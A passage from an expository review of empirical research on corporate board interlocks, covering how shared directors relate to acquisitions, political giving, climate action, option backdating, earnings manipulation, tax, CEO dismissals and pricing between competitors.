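Company records can show that a firm's research budget moved toward the industry average, but not why. Managers might have studied their competitors and matched them, or they might have faced the same costs without ever looking at them. Westphal and colleagues therefore surveyed the chief executives of 600 large companies and obtained 241 responses they could match with complete records.

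The questions described a procedure instead of asking whether the company "imitated" anyone, which few executives would admit. One item asked to what extent the company gathered data on competitors' research spending, compared it with its own, and planned changes to bring itself into line. Others covered different parts of strategy, as well as acquisitions and pay. The companies' outside directors received a second questionnaire, and their answers agreed closely with the chief executives' at the 196 firms where both replied. The responses are therefore unlikely to be just one person's flattering account.

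Westphal and colleagues then combined the survey with records from the years before and after it. Firms whose partners had recently moved closer to their competitors were more likely to report using the procedure, and firms that reported using it later moved closer to their own competitors. As before, the exception was that partners' acquisitions did not affect pay. The survey thus identifies a step between the partner's behavior and the focal firm's, and makes coincidental movement toward the industry average a less convincing explanation.

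The survey is good evidence that firms made deliberate comparisons, but only indirect evidence that interlocks spread the practice. A chief executive can accurately report that the firm studies its competitors without knowing whether the idea came from a shared director, a consultant or a business school.

### When the buyer and the target share a director

An interlock can also connect the buyer and the target in an acquisition. The question is then whether the shared director affects the terms of the deal, rather than whether one firm copies the other. Cai and Sevilir (2012), in *Board Connections and M&A Transactions*, examined 1,664 completed acquisitions between 1996 and 2008 in which both companies were American and publicly traded. The buyer and target had a direct interlock in 65 of them, and only an indirect one, through a third company's board, in another 91.

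A company's shares usually fall when it announces that it is acquiring a public company. After adjusting for market movements, Cai and Sevilir found that buyers lost 2.33 percent on average over five days in deals with no interlock and gained 0.12 percent in deals with a direct interlock, a difference of 2.45 percentage points. Walton College's *Stronger Together?* describes a study of deals worldwide that found a similar advantage of almost 2 percent when a director served both companies.

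The advantage in the American deals seems to have come mostly from a lower price. After adjusting for firm and deal characteristics, Cai and Sevilir found that premiums were 14.4 percentage points lower in deals with a direct interlock. For a target with a market value of $1 billion, that would save the buyer $144 million. The unadjusted difference was about half as large, so the estimate depends heavily on the adjustments. The combined gain to the two companies' shareholders was not significantly higher than in other deals, which suggests that buyers gained largely at the expense of the target's shareholders.

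These ties were unlike most interlocks because in 42 of the 65 deals the shared director was an executive of the buyer. The premium was reduced more in those deals, which is some of the better evidence for representation, since these directors had a career interest in a low price. Buyers with a direct tie also faced fewer rival bidders. Cai and Sevilir suggest that outsiders feared bidding against someone with inside knowledge, because they would tend to win only when they had offered too much. But the targets had also been performing poorly, so other companies may not have wanted to buy them.

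In deals with indirect interlocks, by contrast, the premium was not significantly lower than in unconnected deals, although the buyer's return was 1.67 percentage points higher. The combined gain was also larger, and the merged company later performed better. Cai and Sevilir's explanation is that each side had its own director, so neither could easily gain at the other's expense, but the two could still exchange information about whether the companies were a good match.

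Selection is a serious concern here too, although the direct ties had begun an average of 6.4 years before the deal, so most buyers probably did not create them to prepare for it. The advantage remained after Cai and Sevilir adjusted for earlier business relationships, distance and the buyer's acquisition experience. They also compared connected and unconnected deals by the same buyers, which removes lasting differences in buyer quality. The advantage was still there, but in the regression on these 318 deals it was no longer significant at the 5 percent level.

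Other studies disagree on some of these points. Wu, in an Arizona State University doctoral dissertation, found that interlocked firms were more likely to merge and to complete announced deals, while Cai and Sevilir found no relationship with completion. Wu also found that interlocks made no difference to target shareholders' returns. Social ties may even do harm. Cai and Sevilir cite work by Ishii and Xuan that found lower returns for buyers when executives of the two companies had attended the same school or previously worked at the same firm. Such people may trust each other without knowing much about each other's current business.

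A well-connected board does not necessarily make good acquisitions. Bui, Chung and colleagues studied companies whose directors suddenly died or retired in *The Dark Side of Well-connected Directors* (2024). Companies that lost well-connected directors tended to earn higher returns when they bought private companies, and the researchers suspect that such directors favor deals that do not serve shareholders. This does not contradict Cai and Sevilir, who studied public targets and ties to the target. A director with many connections may encourage too many acquisitions and still know enough about a particular company to avoid overpaying for it.

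## Pair studies: political giving and lobbying

Boards vote on poison pills and acquisitions, but they rarely choose which candidates for Congress the company supports. US law bars companies from giving their own funds to federal candidates, so a company can instead sponsor a political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary donations, mostly from managers, and passes them on. Company staff usually choose the recipients. So if companies that share a director support the same politicians, it is probably not because the director voted the same way on both boards.

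Political giving also has no adoption date. In *Network Analysis of Corporate Political Action*, the codebook for the best-known data of this kind, the sociologist Mark Mizruchi counts 2,279 candidates who received money from just 57 companies. Researchers have therefore relied mainly on pair studies, in which they measure how alike the two firms in every possible pair in a sample behave and test whether an interlock predicts the similarity.

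### How a pair study works

Mizruchi (1993), in *Cohesion, equivalence, and similarity of behavior*, measured how alike two firms' donations were with the formula

similarity = *n*ᵢⱼ / √(*n*ᵢ × *n*ⱼ)

where *n*ᵢ and *n*ⱼ are the numbers of candidates that firms *i* and *j* supported, and *n*ᵢⱼ is the number they both supported. The result is 0 if the firms had no candidate in common and 1 if their lists were identical. Dividing by the square root keeps a PAC that supports hundreds of candidates from looking similar to everyone.

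Suppose that firms A and B share a director, while firm C has no interlocks. A supports 100 candidates and B supports 25, 20 of whom A also supports. Their similarity is 20/√2,500, or 0.40. C supports only four candidates, all from near its headquarters. A also supports one of them and B supports none, so C's similarity is 0.05 with A and 0 with B.

The tied pair has high similarity and the two untied pairs have low similarity, but both low scores result from C's unusual list, so the three pairs are not independent observations. A sample of 57 firms has 57 × 56/2 = 1,596 pairs, and each firm belongs to 56 of them, so a single unusual PAC can lower 56 scores. Ordinary significance tests assume independent observations, so they would make the result look far more certain than it is.

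A permutation test avoids this by keeping the donation scores fixed and shuffling the firms' names in the interlock network. In the example, the one tie is equally likely to fall on AB, AC or BC. It falls on AB, the most similar pair, in a third of the shuffles, so chance alone would produce a result this strong a third of the time. Because the test moves whole firms rather than single pairs, C's two low scores stay together in every shuffle. With 45 firms there are too many orders to try them all, so Mizruchi drew 1,000 at random and counted how many gave a stronger association than the real network.

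This corrects the exaggerated certainty. It does nothing about selection or common shocks, which produce real associations and not accidental ones.

### Direct ties and ties through banks

In a 1989 article, Mizruchi examined the 1980 election donations of 57 firms, mostly the three largest in each of 19 manufacturing industries. He found that two firms gave more similarly if they worked in the same industries, had headquarters close together, or had ties to the same financial institutions. Economic dependence, meaning how far the two firms constrained each other in their markets, also predicted similar giving, but mainly because firms that depended on each other were more likely to produce in the same industries. Indirect ties through banks and insurance companies predicted similar giving better than direct interlocks between the manufacturers.

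The 1993 analysis covers the 990 pairs among the 45 firms that had a direct interlock with at least one other firm in the sample. Average similarity was 0.257, so two PACs that each supported 100 candidates would on average have about 26 in common. Each additional bank or insurer with ties to both firms raised similarity by 0.027, or almost three more shared candidates, and only about six shuffles in 1,000 gave a stronger result. A shared director raised it by 0.009, or about one candidate, and about 24 percent of the shuffles gave a stronger result.

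Together, the two kinds of tie accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in similarity. This version of the analysis left out industry, location and economic dependence, but Mizruchi reported that including them did not change the relative strength of the two.

The evidence that direct ties matter less is weaker than the coefficients suggest. There were only about 76 shared directorships among the 990 pairs, compared with some 570 ties through banks and insurers. The estimate for direct ties is therefore imprecise, and a rough calculation from the published probabilities suggests that their true effect could be as large as that of bank ties. In his 1992 book, *The Structure of Corporate Political Action*, Mizruchi compared the two on five outcomes, including whether firms took the same side when they testified before Congress. Bank ties were the stronger predictor for all five,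 though only slightly for one. This adds some support, but four of the five outcomes came from the same set of donations.

A common bank could matter more than a common director for three reasons. According to Chu and Davis, large banks were recruiting the chief executives of prominent companies to their boards by the 1960s, so the heads of several manufacturers regularly met there and may have persuaded each other. The bank may also have influenced all of them, in which case two manufacturers could give alike without either affecting the other. Or each company may have imitated the others to stay in favor with a lender. Mizruchi concluded that nobody could separate the last two explanations without knowing the companies' motives.

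He also found that direct ties between two firms no longer mattered once he took account of how prominent both firms were in the whole network. In a model that also included indirect ties through other manufacturers, a shared director raised similarity by 0.022, but the figure fell to 0.003 when he added the two firms' joint prominence. Well-connected companies gave to the same candidates whether or not they had ties to each other. The figure for bank ties fell less, from 0.027 to 0.023.

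Mizruchi pointed out that this test may be too severe, because a firm's prominence consists of its ties. Even so, the result raises the same problem as the poison pill studies, where firms with many interlocks adopted pills sooner even if none of their partners had one. Large companies at the center of the network may share political interests that smaller or more isolated companies lack. They might also simply give to the same powerful incumbents.

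### Shared interests or shared background

In a 2005 study, the sociologist Val Burris examined the personal political donations of 761 top executives in 1980, 62 percent of whom had an interlock tie to at least one other executive. Chu and Davis report that the share of donations going to Republicans differed by an average of 34 percentage points between two executives, but by only 24 points if they served on the same board. Serving together mattered much more than working for companies in the same industry or state.

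Common economic interests explain this poorly, since two executives in the same industry should worry about the same taxes and regulations. By contrast, industry did predict similar giving among Mizruchi's PACs. The difference makes sense if a PAC mostly pursues what the company needs from Congress, while a personal check reflects the donor's own views and those of the people around them. It suggests that a board tie may influence board members more than the organization.

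Mizruchi also found that two firms gave more similarly when their headquarters were close together, but not when their plants were. This suggests that personal contact plays a role, since executives tend to live near headquarters. If local business interests explained the pattern, nearby plants should also have predicted similar giving, because a company with a large factory in a district has good reason to support the local representative. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, since PACs may just favor politicians from the company's home state.

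Shared class background is harder to rule out. Many executives attended the same few universities and belonged to the same clubs, and boards tend to recruit people a director already knows. An executive with mostly Republican friends would then tend to join boards with other Republicans. The ten-point gap that Burris found could have existed before the executives served on a board together.

Neither Mizruchi's data nor Burris's can settle this, because both cover a single election. A tie formed a year before the election counts the same as one formed 20 years before. We can't tell whether two people or companies became more alike after their tie formed, or which of them supported a candidate first. The studies are good evidence that ties and political similarity were correlated in 1980, but fairly weak evidence of transmission.

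### The network since 1980

The corporate network of 1980 no longer exists. Mizruchi's strongest result depended on banks being its hubs, a role they had largely lost by 1997, before the network as a whole began to thin out. Between 2000 and 2010, the average number of steps between two companies in the main part of the S&P 500 network rose from 3.21 to 4.23. In 2000, the food company Sara Lee could reach more than 80 percent of S&P 500 boards within three steps. Ten years later, the best-placed company, United Technologies, could reach barely 60 percent.

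Chu and Davis traced the change to how boards chose new directors. In 1997, someone with three or more seats was 2.2 times as likely as someone with one seat to gain another within a year. By 2009, they were only 0.66 times as likely. Most of this shift came abruptly between 2002 and 2003, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when people began to see a long list of directorships as a sign of inattention. From 2004, Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote, recommended withholding votes from anyone on more than six boards. Fewer than ten people were over the limit, so the rule can't have changed the network much. When Chu and Davis simulated boards keeping their 1997 to 2002 hiring preferences, the average distance between companies in 2010 stayed close to its mid-1990s level.

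They then simulated how the thinner network would affect the pattern Burris had found. They gave each executive an initial political leaning and moved it slightly toward the leanings of fellow directors. On the 1997 network, two executives on the same board differed by an average of 24 points in the share they gave to Republicans, compared with 37 points for a random pair. On the 2010 network, the difference between executives on the same board was 30 points. The extra similarity fell by about half because each executive had fewer colleagues from other companies to pull him or her toward the middle.

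This prediction assumes that influence caused the gap Burris found. If the executives' backgrounds caused it, they would donate much as before regardless of how many boards they shared, and a thinner network would have little effect on corporate politics.

In *Interlock Globally, Act Domestically* (2017), Joshua Murray tested whether corporate political unity had declined. According to Newswise, he studied 127 of the world's 500 largest companies, all American or with American subsidiaries. He looked only at congressional races without an incumbent, because corporate PACs tend to support incumbents whatever their politics. When two companies gave in the same race, they almost never supported opposing candidates, and they were more united when there were more close races. Domestic interlocks did not predict this unity, but American companies gave more similarly if their directors also served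 on foreign boards.

Murray argues that international ties have taken over from domestic ones. In his doctoral dissertation, he also found unified political behavior among pairs of firms based in different countries that shared directors. But a company whose directors sit on foreign boards is probably a large multinational with the usual interests in trade and taxes. Such companies may agree about candidates even if sharing directors has no effect, as Mizruchi's prominent firms did. Murray's test was also undemanding because he compared corporate PACs with ideological ones, which split completely along party lines.

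Whatever explains the foreign ties, his results challenge the view that domestic interlocks held corporate politics together, because companies still supported the same candidates after the domestic network thinned out. Something else may have replaced the interlocks. Murray and Jordan (2019), in *Sources of Continued Corporate Dominance*, point to a stable group of highly connected individuals and a growing network of policy-planning organizations. Alternatively, interlocks may never have been very important, and executives who met on boards in 1980 may already have been meeting elsewhere.

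Singh (2023), a University of Pennsylvania thesis that extended Chu and Davis's methods to years after 2010, found further strong declines in interlocks, although female and non-American directors became better connected. Still, *Across the Boards* (Lerner and Osgood, 2022) reports that the 500 largest public companies in the United States had an average of 4.18 interlocks in 2015. Fewer interlocks give companies fewer partners to learn from, but a single tie could still matter as much as before.

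### Climate policy

Lerner and Osgood provide the best evidence on that question for political behavior. They studied how support for climate action spread among nearly all publicly traded US firms, following each firm from year to year instead of comparing pairs at one time. For each firm and year, they counted the interlocked firms that had taken a given action the year before. They included only interlocks that existed in both years, which excluded directors who joined in the year the firm acted.

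They examined four actions: having an executive in charge of sustainability, reporting emissions to the voluntary Carbon Disclosure Project, belonging to a coalition that supports climate policy, and lobbying the federal government on climate. The table gives the published estimates of how likely a typical firm was to take each action in a given year.

| Action | Years | No interlocked firm had done so | One interlocked firm had done so |
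|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainability executive | 2004–2020 | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Emissions reporting | 2006–2019 | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Pro-climate coalition | 1995–2019 | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Climate lobbying | 2000–2017 | 1.2% | 4.2% |

The last three increases seem slightly too large. The model uses a transformed count of interlocked firms, so the effect of going from zero to one firm is 0.88 times the coefficient. Lerner and Osgood appear to have made this adjustment only for sustainability executives. Making it for the others gives increases of about 1.3, 0.9 and 2.6 percentage points, which are still large for such rare actions.

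The model behind these estimates controls for all lasting differences between firms, such as corporate culture, and for any change that affected a whole industry in a particular year. It also adjusts for each firm's size and total number of interlocks.

The adjustments also show how misleading a raw comparison would be. Firms with a tie to a company that had a sustainability executive were 4.64 times as likely as other firms to create the post. In the adjusted estimates, a firm with one such tie was only about 1.5 times as likely to have one. The coefficient fell by 78 percent from the simplest model to the strictest, and by 89 percent for emissions reporting. Since the differences the model adjusts for explain so much of the association, other differences may well explain some of the rest. For example, a firm gradually growing more concerned about climate change might recruit a director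 from a like-minded company two years before it acted.

Emissions reporting is the least secure of the four results. When Lerner and Osgood added the firm's own reporting in the previous year to the strictest model, the association with its partners' reporting turned negative. That type of model has known biases, so the negative figure is not good evidence that firms avoid what their partners do, but the other three associations survived the same test. The main models also use ordinary standard errors, which treat observations as independent. As with the pairs, they are not, since a sustainability executive who stays for ten years appears in ten observations of the same firm. But the estimates are all more than ten times their standard errors, so the true uncertainty would have to be several times larger to make them doubtful.

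A shared director who favors climate action might vote for it on both boards without either company affecting the other. Lerner and Osgood therefore looked at indirect interlocks, where nobody sits on both boards. These also predicted all four actions. For sustainability executives, the coefficient was 1.77, compared with 1.78 for direct ties in the same model.

Lerner and Osgood argue that selection is very unlikely to explain the indirect ties, because no company would choose a director for that person's colleagues on another board. That rules out deliberate selection, but similar companies can still end up close together in the network unintentionally. If firms that care about climate recruit from the same circles, firms two steps apart will tend to resemble each other. The indirect ties are better evidence against the explanation that a shared director simply voted the same way on both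 boards.

Membership in coalitions that opposed climate action also spread between interlocked firms, though more weakly than membership in coalitions that supported it. The lobbying measure in the table counts lobbying on either side. Lerner and Osgood used coalition memberships to infer which side each firm was on and found that lobbying on both sides tended to spread. Directors may pass on the idea that a company should take part in the debate, along with practical knowledge of how to do it. But the same pattern could arise if firms with a similar stake in fossil fuels happened to share directors.

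If economic interest were the whole explanation, firms in the most carbon-intensive industries should have ignored partners that supported climate action. Lerner and Osgood found that these firms followed their partners about as much as other firms did. They could not check this with their strictest model because the carbon data did not vary over time.

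## Large panels: misconduct, accounting, executive evaluation and prices

Davis followed 500 companies and Mizruchi 57. Later researchers could follow thousands of companies from year to year using commercial databases such as RiskMetrics (whose records of directors begin in 1996) and BoardEx. A dataset that tracks the same firms over time like this is called a panel.

A panel lets researchers use fixed effects. The separate term for each year in the study by Westphal and colleagues was a year fixed effect. A firm fixed effect gives each company its own baseline, so the analysis compares the company with itself in other years instead of with other companies. Neither kind of fixed effect controls for a change specific to the tied firms, such as the arrival of a chief executive who wants looser accounting and picks directors who will tolerate it.

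Panels also show when each tie began and ended. In 2006 The Corporate Library, a governance research firm, reported that companies involved in the stock option backdating scandal tended to share directors. According to *Companies Fire Back at Backdating Report* (2006), some of the companies objected that the report wrongly implied that the directors had served at the same time. The timing matters because a director who joins a board after it has adopted a practice cannot have brought it there.

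### Backdated stock options

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, normally the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose a company grants options on 100,000 shares on June 30, when the price is $50, but dates the grant June 5, when the price was $40. The executive can now buy at $40 and is immediately $1 million better off. The company should have reported that $1 million as an expense, but the false date let it avoid doing so.

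The public learned about backdating, the falsifying of option grant dates, from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation in March 2006, after companies had been doing it for years. That makes it a better test of transmission than the poison pill, which any director in 1986 could read about in the newspaper. A board in 1999 had to hear about backdating privately or think of it independently. Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby (2009), in *Option Backdating and Board Interlocks*, considered it unlikely that so many firms in so many industries had each invented the practice.

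They found that a firm was more likely to start backdating if one of its directors sat on the board of a firm that had already backdated. The increase was about one-third of the average probability. For example, if 6 percent of firms started in a typical year, a tie to an earlier backdater would add about two percentage points. Firms were also more likely to start when their directors received options at the same time as the executives. Board size, board independence and several other common measures of good governance made little difference.

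Bizjak and colleagues had to infer who was backdating, so they classified a grant as backdated if the share price did much better after the grant date than before it (Dechow and Tan 2017, *How Do Accounting Practices Spread?*). Some companies must have met this test by luck, and others may have timed real grants to come just before good news, which is a different practice. But the method has the advantage of not depending on who got caught. If investigators who find backdating at one company then examine its directors' other boards, a list of companies that were caught will contain too many interlocks.

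Because backdating was secret, companies could not have learned it from the press, but they could have learned it through private channels other than interlocks. Bizjak and colleagues found that companies were also more likely to take up backdating if they had the same auditor as a company that backdated or were in the same area. They doubted that law firms had played a prominent role, since the authorities had not taken action against any. Dechow and Tan disagreed, pointing out that regulators concentrate on a company's own officers, and tested whether law firms played a role using 13,912 company-years from 1997 to 2006. They counted a company as a backdater if it later corrected its accounts because of backdating. The odds of backdating were 53 to 88 percent higher when a company's law firm had another client that backdated, and the link remained after they took account of interlocks and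 location.

Among the 23 larger law firms, the share of clients that backdated ranged from zero to about 14 percent. The larger audit firms did not differ significantly in this share, which casts some doubt on the earlier finding about auditors. Dechow and Tan also found no sign that companies had switched to law firms with backdating clients in order to backdate. Davis's study of poison pills left open whether lawyers had spread them, and the backdating evidence makes that more plausible. Part of the apparent effect of a board tie to an earlier backdater may come from the two companies having the same lawyers.

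### Manipulated earnings

A company manages earnings when it uses accounting choices to make its profits look better than they are. If those choices break accounting rules, it may have to publish corrected accounts, called a restatement. *Board Interlocks and Earnings Management Contagion* (Chiu, Teoh and Tian, 2010) combined restatements with records of directors at 2,403 mostly large American companies from 1997 to 2001.

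They first tested whether restatements themselves spread. A firm's odds of restating were 48 percent higher if it shared a director with a firm that had restated in the same year or the two years before. This is hard to interpret, because a director who has just been through a restatement may check the other company's books more carefully, which would spread the correction rather than the manipulation. Restatements are also public, so other firms can respond to them without sharing a director. Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015), in *Evidence on Contagion in Management of Earnings*, found companies that began to manage earnings after a restatement by another firm in the same industry or metropolitan area. The American Accounting Association describes this as "public contagion".

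Chiu and colleagues therefore looked at the period when each manipulation began and was still secret. They used news reports and company filings to date the start at 118 firms. Of these firms, 28.8 percent shared a director with another firm that had begun manipulating its accounts in the same year or the previous two, compared with 18.7 percent of the other observations. Adjusted for size, performance, governance and other characteristics, a firm's chance of starting in a given year was 1.96 percent with such a tie and 0.98 percent without one.

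The doubling is large, but it depends on few cases. About 34 of the 118 manipulators had a tie to another manipulator. At the other firms' rate, about 22 would have had one, so the raw difference is about a dozen companies. The study can also count only manipulators that later restated their accounts. An auditor who discovers false accounts at one company has a reason to check its directors' other boards, which would make interlocked manipulators easier to find.

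Chiu and colleagues found that, after controlling for ties to manipulators, firms with more interlocks in total were somewhat less likely to manipulate their accounts. They concluded that honest accounting spreads too. But the estimate fell just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level, and well-connected firms may manipulate less because they attract more scrutiny.

#### Which directors mattered

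The shared director's position at the focal firm mattered. When the director chaired the audit committee, which oversees the accounts, the additional effect was 3.6 times the effect of an ordinary tie to a manipulator. The additional effect was 2.4 times that of an ordinary tie for the chair of the board and 1.8 times for an ordinary member of the audit committee. Chiu and colleagues reported no significant additional effect when the director was the firm's chief executive, but the coefficient was 0.641, almost the same as the 0.631 for audit committee members. The estimate for chief executives was less precise, so its lack of significance is weak evidence that they mattered less.

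Zhang's *Directors Career Concerns* found a similar pattern for committees among firms that shared a director with a company facing a proxy contest, in which dissident shareholders try to replace directors. These firms cut their chief executives' pay more if the shared director sat on the compensation committee, and reduced earnings management more if the director sat on the audit committee. Shi, by contrast, found that the finance committee mattered little for dividends and share sales, perhaps because the full board discusses those at length but leaves accounting details to a few members.

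#### Whether the tie came first

If companies that want to manipulate their accounts recruit directors with experience of it, the effect of a tie to a manipulator should be strongest for new directors. Chiu and colleagues found no additional effect for tied directors hired in the past three years, or for directors who had joined after serving at a manipulator. They also found that firms with a tie to a manipulator at any time were not generally more prone to manipulation, and that the tie's effect at the relevant time remained.

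The possibility that a lax director had allowed manipulation at both companies was harder to exclude. When Chiu and colleagues added an indicator for every year in which a director with past or future experience of manipulation served on the board, the effect of the tie was no longer significant. But the coefficient fell only from 0.707 to 0.662, so the test mainly shows that the sample was too small to separate a director's character from what the director had seen elsewhere. The published version, *Board interlocks and earnings management contagion* (2013), reports that deliberate irregularities spread more strongly than errors. This is some evidence against laxness, since an inattentive director should miss both.

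*Board Interlocks and the Diffusion of Disclosure Policy* (Cai, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2014) examines companies that stopped publishing quarterly forecasts of their own earnings. Its main strength is timing. Stopping has a clear date, and the study uses the timing of interlocks to separate a director's influence from the tendency of similar firms to share directors. Sharing a director with a company that had already stopped made a firm more likely to stop, particularly if stopping had gone well at the other company. This looks more like learning from experience than a fixed dislike of forecasts, which would presumably have led the director to oppose them on both boards however the first attempt turned out.

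### Tax and governance

A company's accounts partly show its tax rate but often don't show how it lowered that rate. Brown and Drake (2014), in *Network ties among low-tax firms*, found that firms with more board ties to low-tax firms had lower cash effective tax rates (cash taxes paid as a share of pretax profit). The relationship was stronger when the two companies had similar operations and strategies, and when an executive had created the tie. Shi found weaker effects for executives' ties. But tax planning is technical, and an executive who has used a scheme can explain it better than a director who has only approved it.

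Ties to low-tax firms also mattered more when both companies used the same local auditor. The auditor may have been the source of the idea, or may have helped the second company carry out what the shared director had only described.

*Offshore Expertise for Onshore Companies* (2017) studied US firms whose directors had connections to companies in the Bahamas, Bermuda or the Cayman Islands. Having or gaining such a director was associated with an effective tax rate roughly one to three percentage points lower, which is $10 million to $30 million a year for a company with $1 billion in pretax profit. But a company that had already decided to move profits offshore might have hired the director for that purpose.

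Selection and transmission can both make governance practices similar at two firms that share a director. Bouwman (2011), in *Corporate Governance Propagation through Overlapping Directors*, tried to separate the two. Firms look for directors whose other companies have similar governance, which she calls the familiarity effect. The match is imperfect because firms also care about a candidate's experience and other qualities. The director then moves the firm's practices closer to those of the other companies, which Bouwman calls the influence effect.

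Suppose outsiders hold 60 percent of the seats on a company's board, and it recruits a director from a company where they hold 70 percent. If the first company's share later rises to 65 percent, the initial similarity reflects selection and the rise may reflect influence. Bouwman found evidence of both effects, which led practices to converge among firms that shared directors. Convergence alone doesn't establish influence, because a company with an unusually low share might have moved toward the norm anyway. *Peer Effects in Corporate Governance Practices* (2021) later used changes in state law as a test and also found that takeover defenses spread between interlocked firms.

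### Judging chief executives

An interlock can influence a board even when no practice passes between the companies. *Interlocked Benchmarking* (Chen, Duchin and Fich, 2025) proposes that directors judge a chief executive against the other companies on whose boards they sit. The study covered 2,590 public companies from 1997 to 2019. For each outside director, it ranked the annual stock returns of the companies on whose boards that director sat.

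About 1.3 percent of directors with several board seats missed more than a quarter of a board's meetings in a year. The rate was 0.6 percentage points lower at the director's worst-performing company and about 0.5 points higher at the best-performing one. Directors evidently paid more attention to the company that was doing worst.

The design rules out many alternative explanations. Suppose Ann and Bob both sit on the board of a company whose shares fell by 5 percent. Ann's other companies did well, but Bob's other company lost 20 percent, so the first company is the worst performer for Ann but not for Bob. A firm-by-year fixed effect compares Ann with Bob at the same company in the same year, so the company's bad results cannot explain why Ann attends more than Bob. A director-by-year fixed effect compares Ann's attendance there with her attendance at her other boards that year, so her general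 diligence cannot explain why she attends more there. The attendance result held when both fixed effects were included together.

The comparison for dismissals is less strict because a company either dismisses its chief executive or keeps him. Ann and Bob therefore have the same outcome, and a firm-by-year effect would leave no variation to explain. Chen and colleagues instead used firm, director-by-year and industry-by-year fixed effects and controlled for performance. A company was 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points more likely to dismiss its chief executive if it was the worst performer among a director's companies. The average dismissal rate was 2.5 percent.

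In a separate analysis of whole boards, they calculated the share of outside directors for whom the company was the worst performer. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share had about half the effect on dismissals of a one-standard-deviation fall in the company's own stock return. The association was smaller, but still present, among companies that had outperformed their industry.

The most convincing check uses 409 directors who died, fell ill or retired from all their boards. Chen and colleagues calculated how the company each director left would have ranked among that director's other companies had the director stayed. The ranking predicted dismissals while these directors served but not after they left. If a hidden economic link between the companies were the only explanation, the ranking should have kept predicting dismissals. The ranking for a similar company's board did not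 predict dismissals either.

A further test used the 2008 financial crisis, when bank shares fell so far that directors who also sat on bank boards saw their other companies as better by comparison. Companies with such directors dismissed fewer chief executives, but the estimated drop was about as large as the average dismissal rate. The share of directors who saw the company as their worst performer had fallen by only about three percentage points, which seems far too little to produce that drop, so something else about these companies probably contributed.

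Only directors on the committees that monitor management seem to have had an effect, and the effect was stronger when they held many seats. Shi, by contrast, found that busy directors transmitted corporate actions less. Both results make sense if a busy director has little time to explain a policy to colleagues but can still remember which of several companies is doing worst.

This comparison does not appear to help shareholders. Shares fell 3.4 percent around a dismissal announcement when the company was the worst performer for at least half its outside directors, and 1.0 percent when it was the worst for fewer than a quarter. Later changes in profitability were also less favorable. Chen and colleagues conclude that directors use a mental shortcut, but companies that looked worst to many directors might also have had deeper problems that the performance measures missed.

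If the effect is real, one company's success makes another company more likely to dismiss its chief executive. Researchers who looked only for similar behavior would miss this, as they would miss second-order imitation.

### Profits and prices between competitors

Most interlock studies contain few direct rivals because the Clayton Act restricts board ties between competitors. Gopalan, Li and Zaldokas (2026), in *Board Connections, Firm Profitability, and Product Market Actions*, looked for these ties. They treated companies as product-market peers if the product descriptions in their annual reports were similar enough. They found 1,493 cases between 1999 and 2018 in which a firm gained a direct tie to a peer and 4,085 in which it gained an indirect one.

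They matched each of these firms with another in the same industry that had similar size, profitability and market value but gained no such tie that year, and compared the two over the three years before and after. For direct ties, the estimated change in gross margin (the share of sales left after the direct cost of the goods) was on average 0.8 percentage points higher at the tied firm than at its match. For a company with $1 billion in sales, that means $8 million more in gross profit a year.

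Gopalan and colleagues studied prices using store records of 2.7 million consumer products. They compared a firm's prices in categories where its new partner also sold with its prices in other categories in the same quarter. For example, a company's prices might rise faster for natural mozzarella, which both firms sell, than for a product its partner doesn't sell. The table gives the main estimates.

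| Outcome | After a new direct tie | After a new indirect tie |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | +0.8 percentage points | +0.4 percentage points |
| Operating margin | +1.4 percentage points | +0.8 percentage points |
| Price growth per quarter in shared categories | +0.22 percentage points | +0.06 percentage points |
| New products per quarter | −2.21 | −1.13 |
| Similarity of sales territories (0 to 1) | No detectable change | −0.0037 |

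Gross margins at directly tied firms began to rise significantly only in the second year after the tie formed, and there was no sign of a difference beforehand. The evidence from store records is weaker than the number of products suggests, because only 52 pairs of companies gained a direct tie. In some of the ties, a director of one company was a senior executive of the other.

A firm that expects its profits to rise might be able to attract a well-known director from its own industry, in which case the director would not have caused the rise. Gopalan and colleagues therefore examined 2,114 indirect ties that arose from changes on other companies' boards. Gross margin still rose by 0.7 percentage points. In the 60 cases where the tie came from a merger between two intermediate companies, operating margin rose significantly, but gross margin rose by only 0.2 points, which was not significant.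 The firm's own choice of directors is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

### Copying or coordination

Higher margins could mean that a shared director brought useful practices from one company to the other. They could also mean that the two companies began to compete less, with or without an explicit agreement. A director who knows both companies may discourage one from cutting prices because the other would match the cut, which could keep margins higher without either company copying the other.

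Gopalan and colleagues looked for several signs of copying but found no significant changes in governance practices, patents, joint research or labor costs, and overhead costs did not fall. Ties to companies outside the firm's product market brought no similar rise in profits, though they should have helped too if shared directors generally made companies more efficient. Together with higher prices and fewer new products, these null results favor coordination over copying or general efficiency gains as the explanation.

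A director from a rival might still teach a company something about the market they share, for example that customers would accept a higher price. This would raise prices only where the two companies overlap, just as coordination would. Learning of this kind explains the decline in new products less well, but that result comes from a looser comparison between firms, and the company could already have been running out of ideas when it recruited the director.

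The evidence on sales territories is weaker still. Territories moved apart by less than 4 percent of a standard deviation after indirect ties and did not change after direct ties, where one would expect coordination to be easiest. Gopalan and colleagues suggest that directly tied firms can raise prices without separating, while indirectly tied firms move apart because they trust each other less. That is possible, but they would presumably also have counted a separation after direct ties as evidence of coordination.

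They also compared the director network with convictions for collusion. In a given year, about 58 of every 100,000 directly tied pairs of companies were in a cartel that led to a conviction, as were 61 of every 100,000 pairs linked through one other company. The figure fell to 17 for pairs with two companies between them and 4 for pairs with three. Part of this decline is probably because companies close together in the network are more often in the same business, and only companies in the same business have much reason to collude. About 70 percent of the convicted pairs had neither a direct tie nor a link through a single company, so cartels can form without either.

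Copying and coordination can also occur in the same industry. The technology leaks that Cabezon and Hoberg studied make competitors more alike and lower the industry's profits. Gopalan and colleagues argue that this does not conflict with their result, because a firm can still gain by joining a network that harms its industry.

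## How similar firms can look as if they copy each other

Selection can make firms appear to copy their interlock partners even when each firm decides alone. The size of this false effect depends on how strongly boards favor directors from similar firms and how much that similarity affects whether a firm adopts the practice.

### An example with no influence in it

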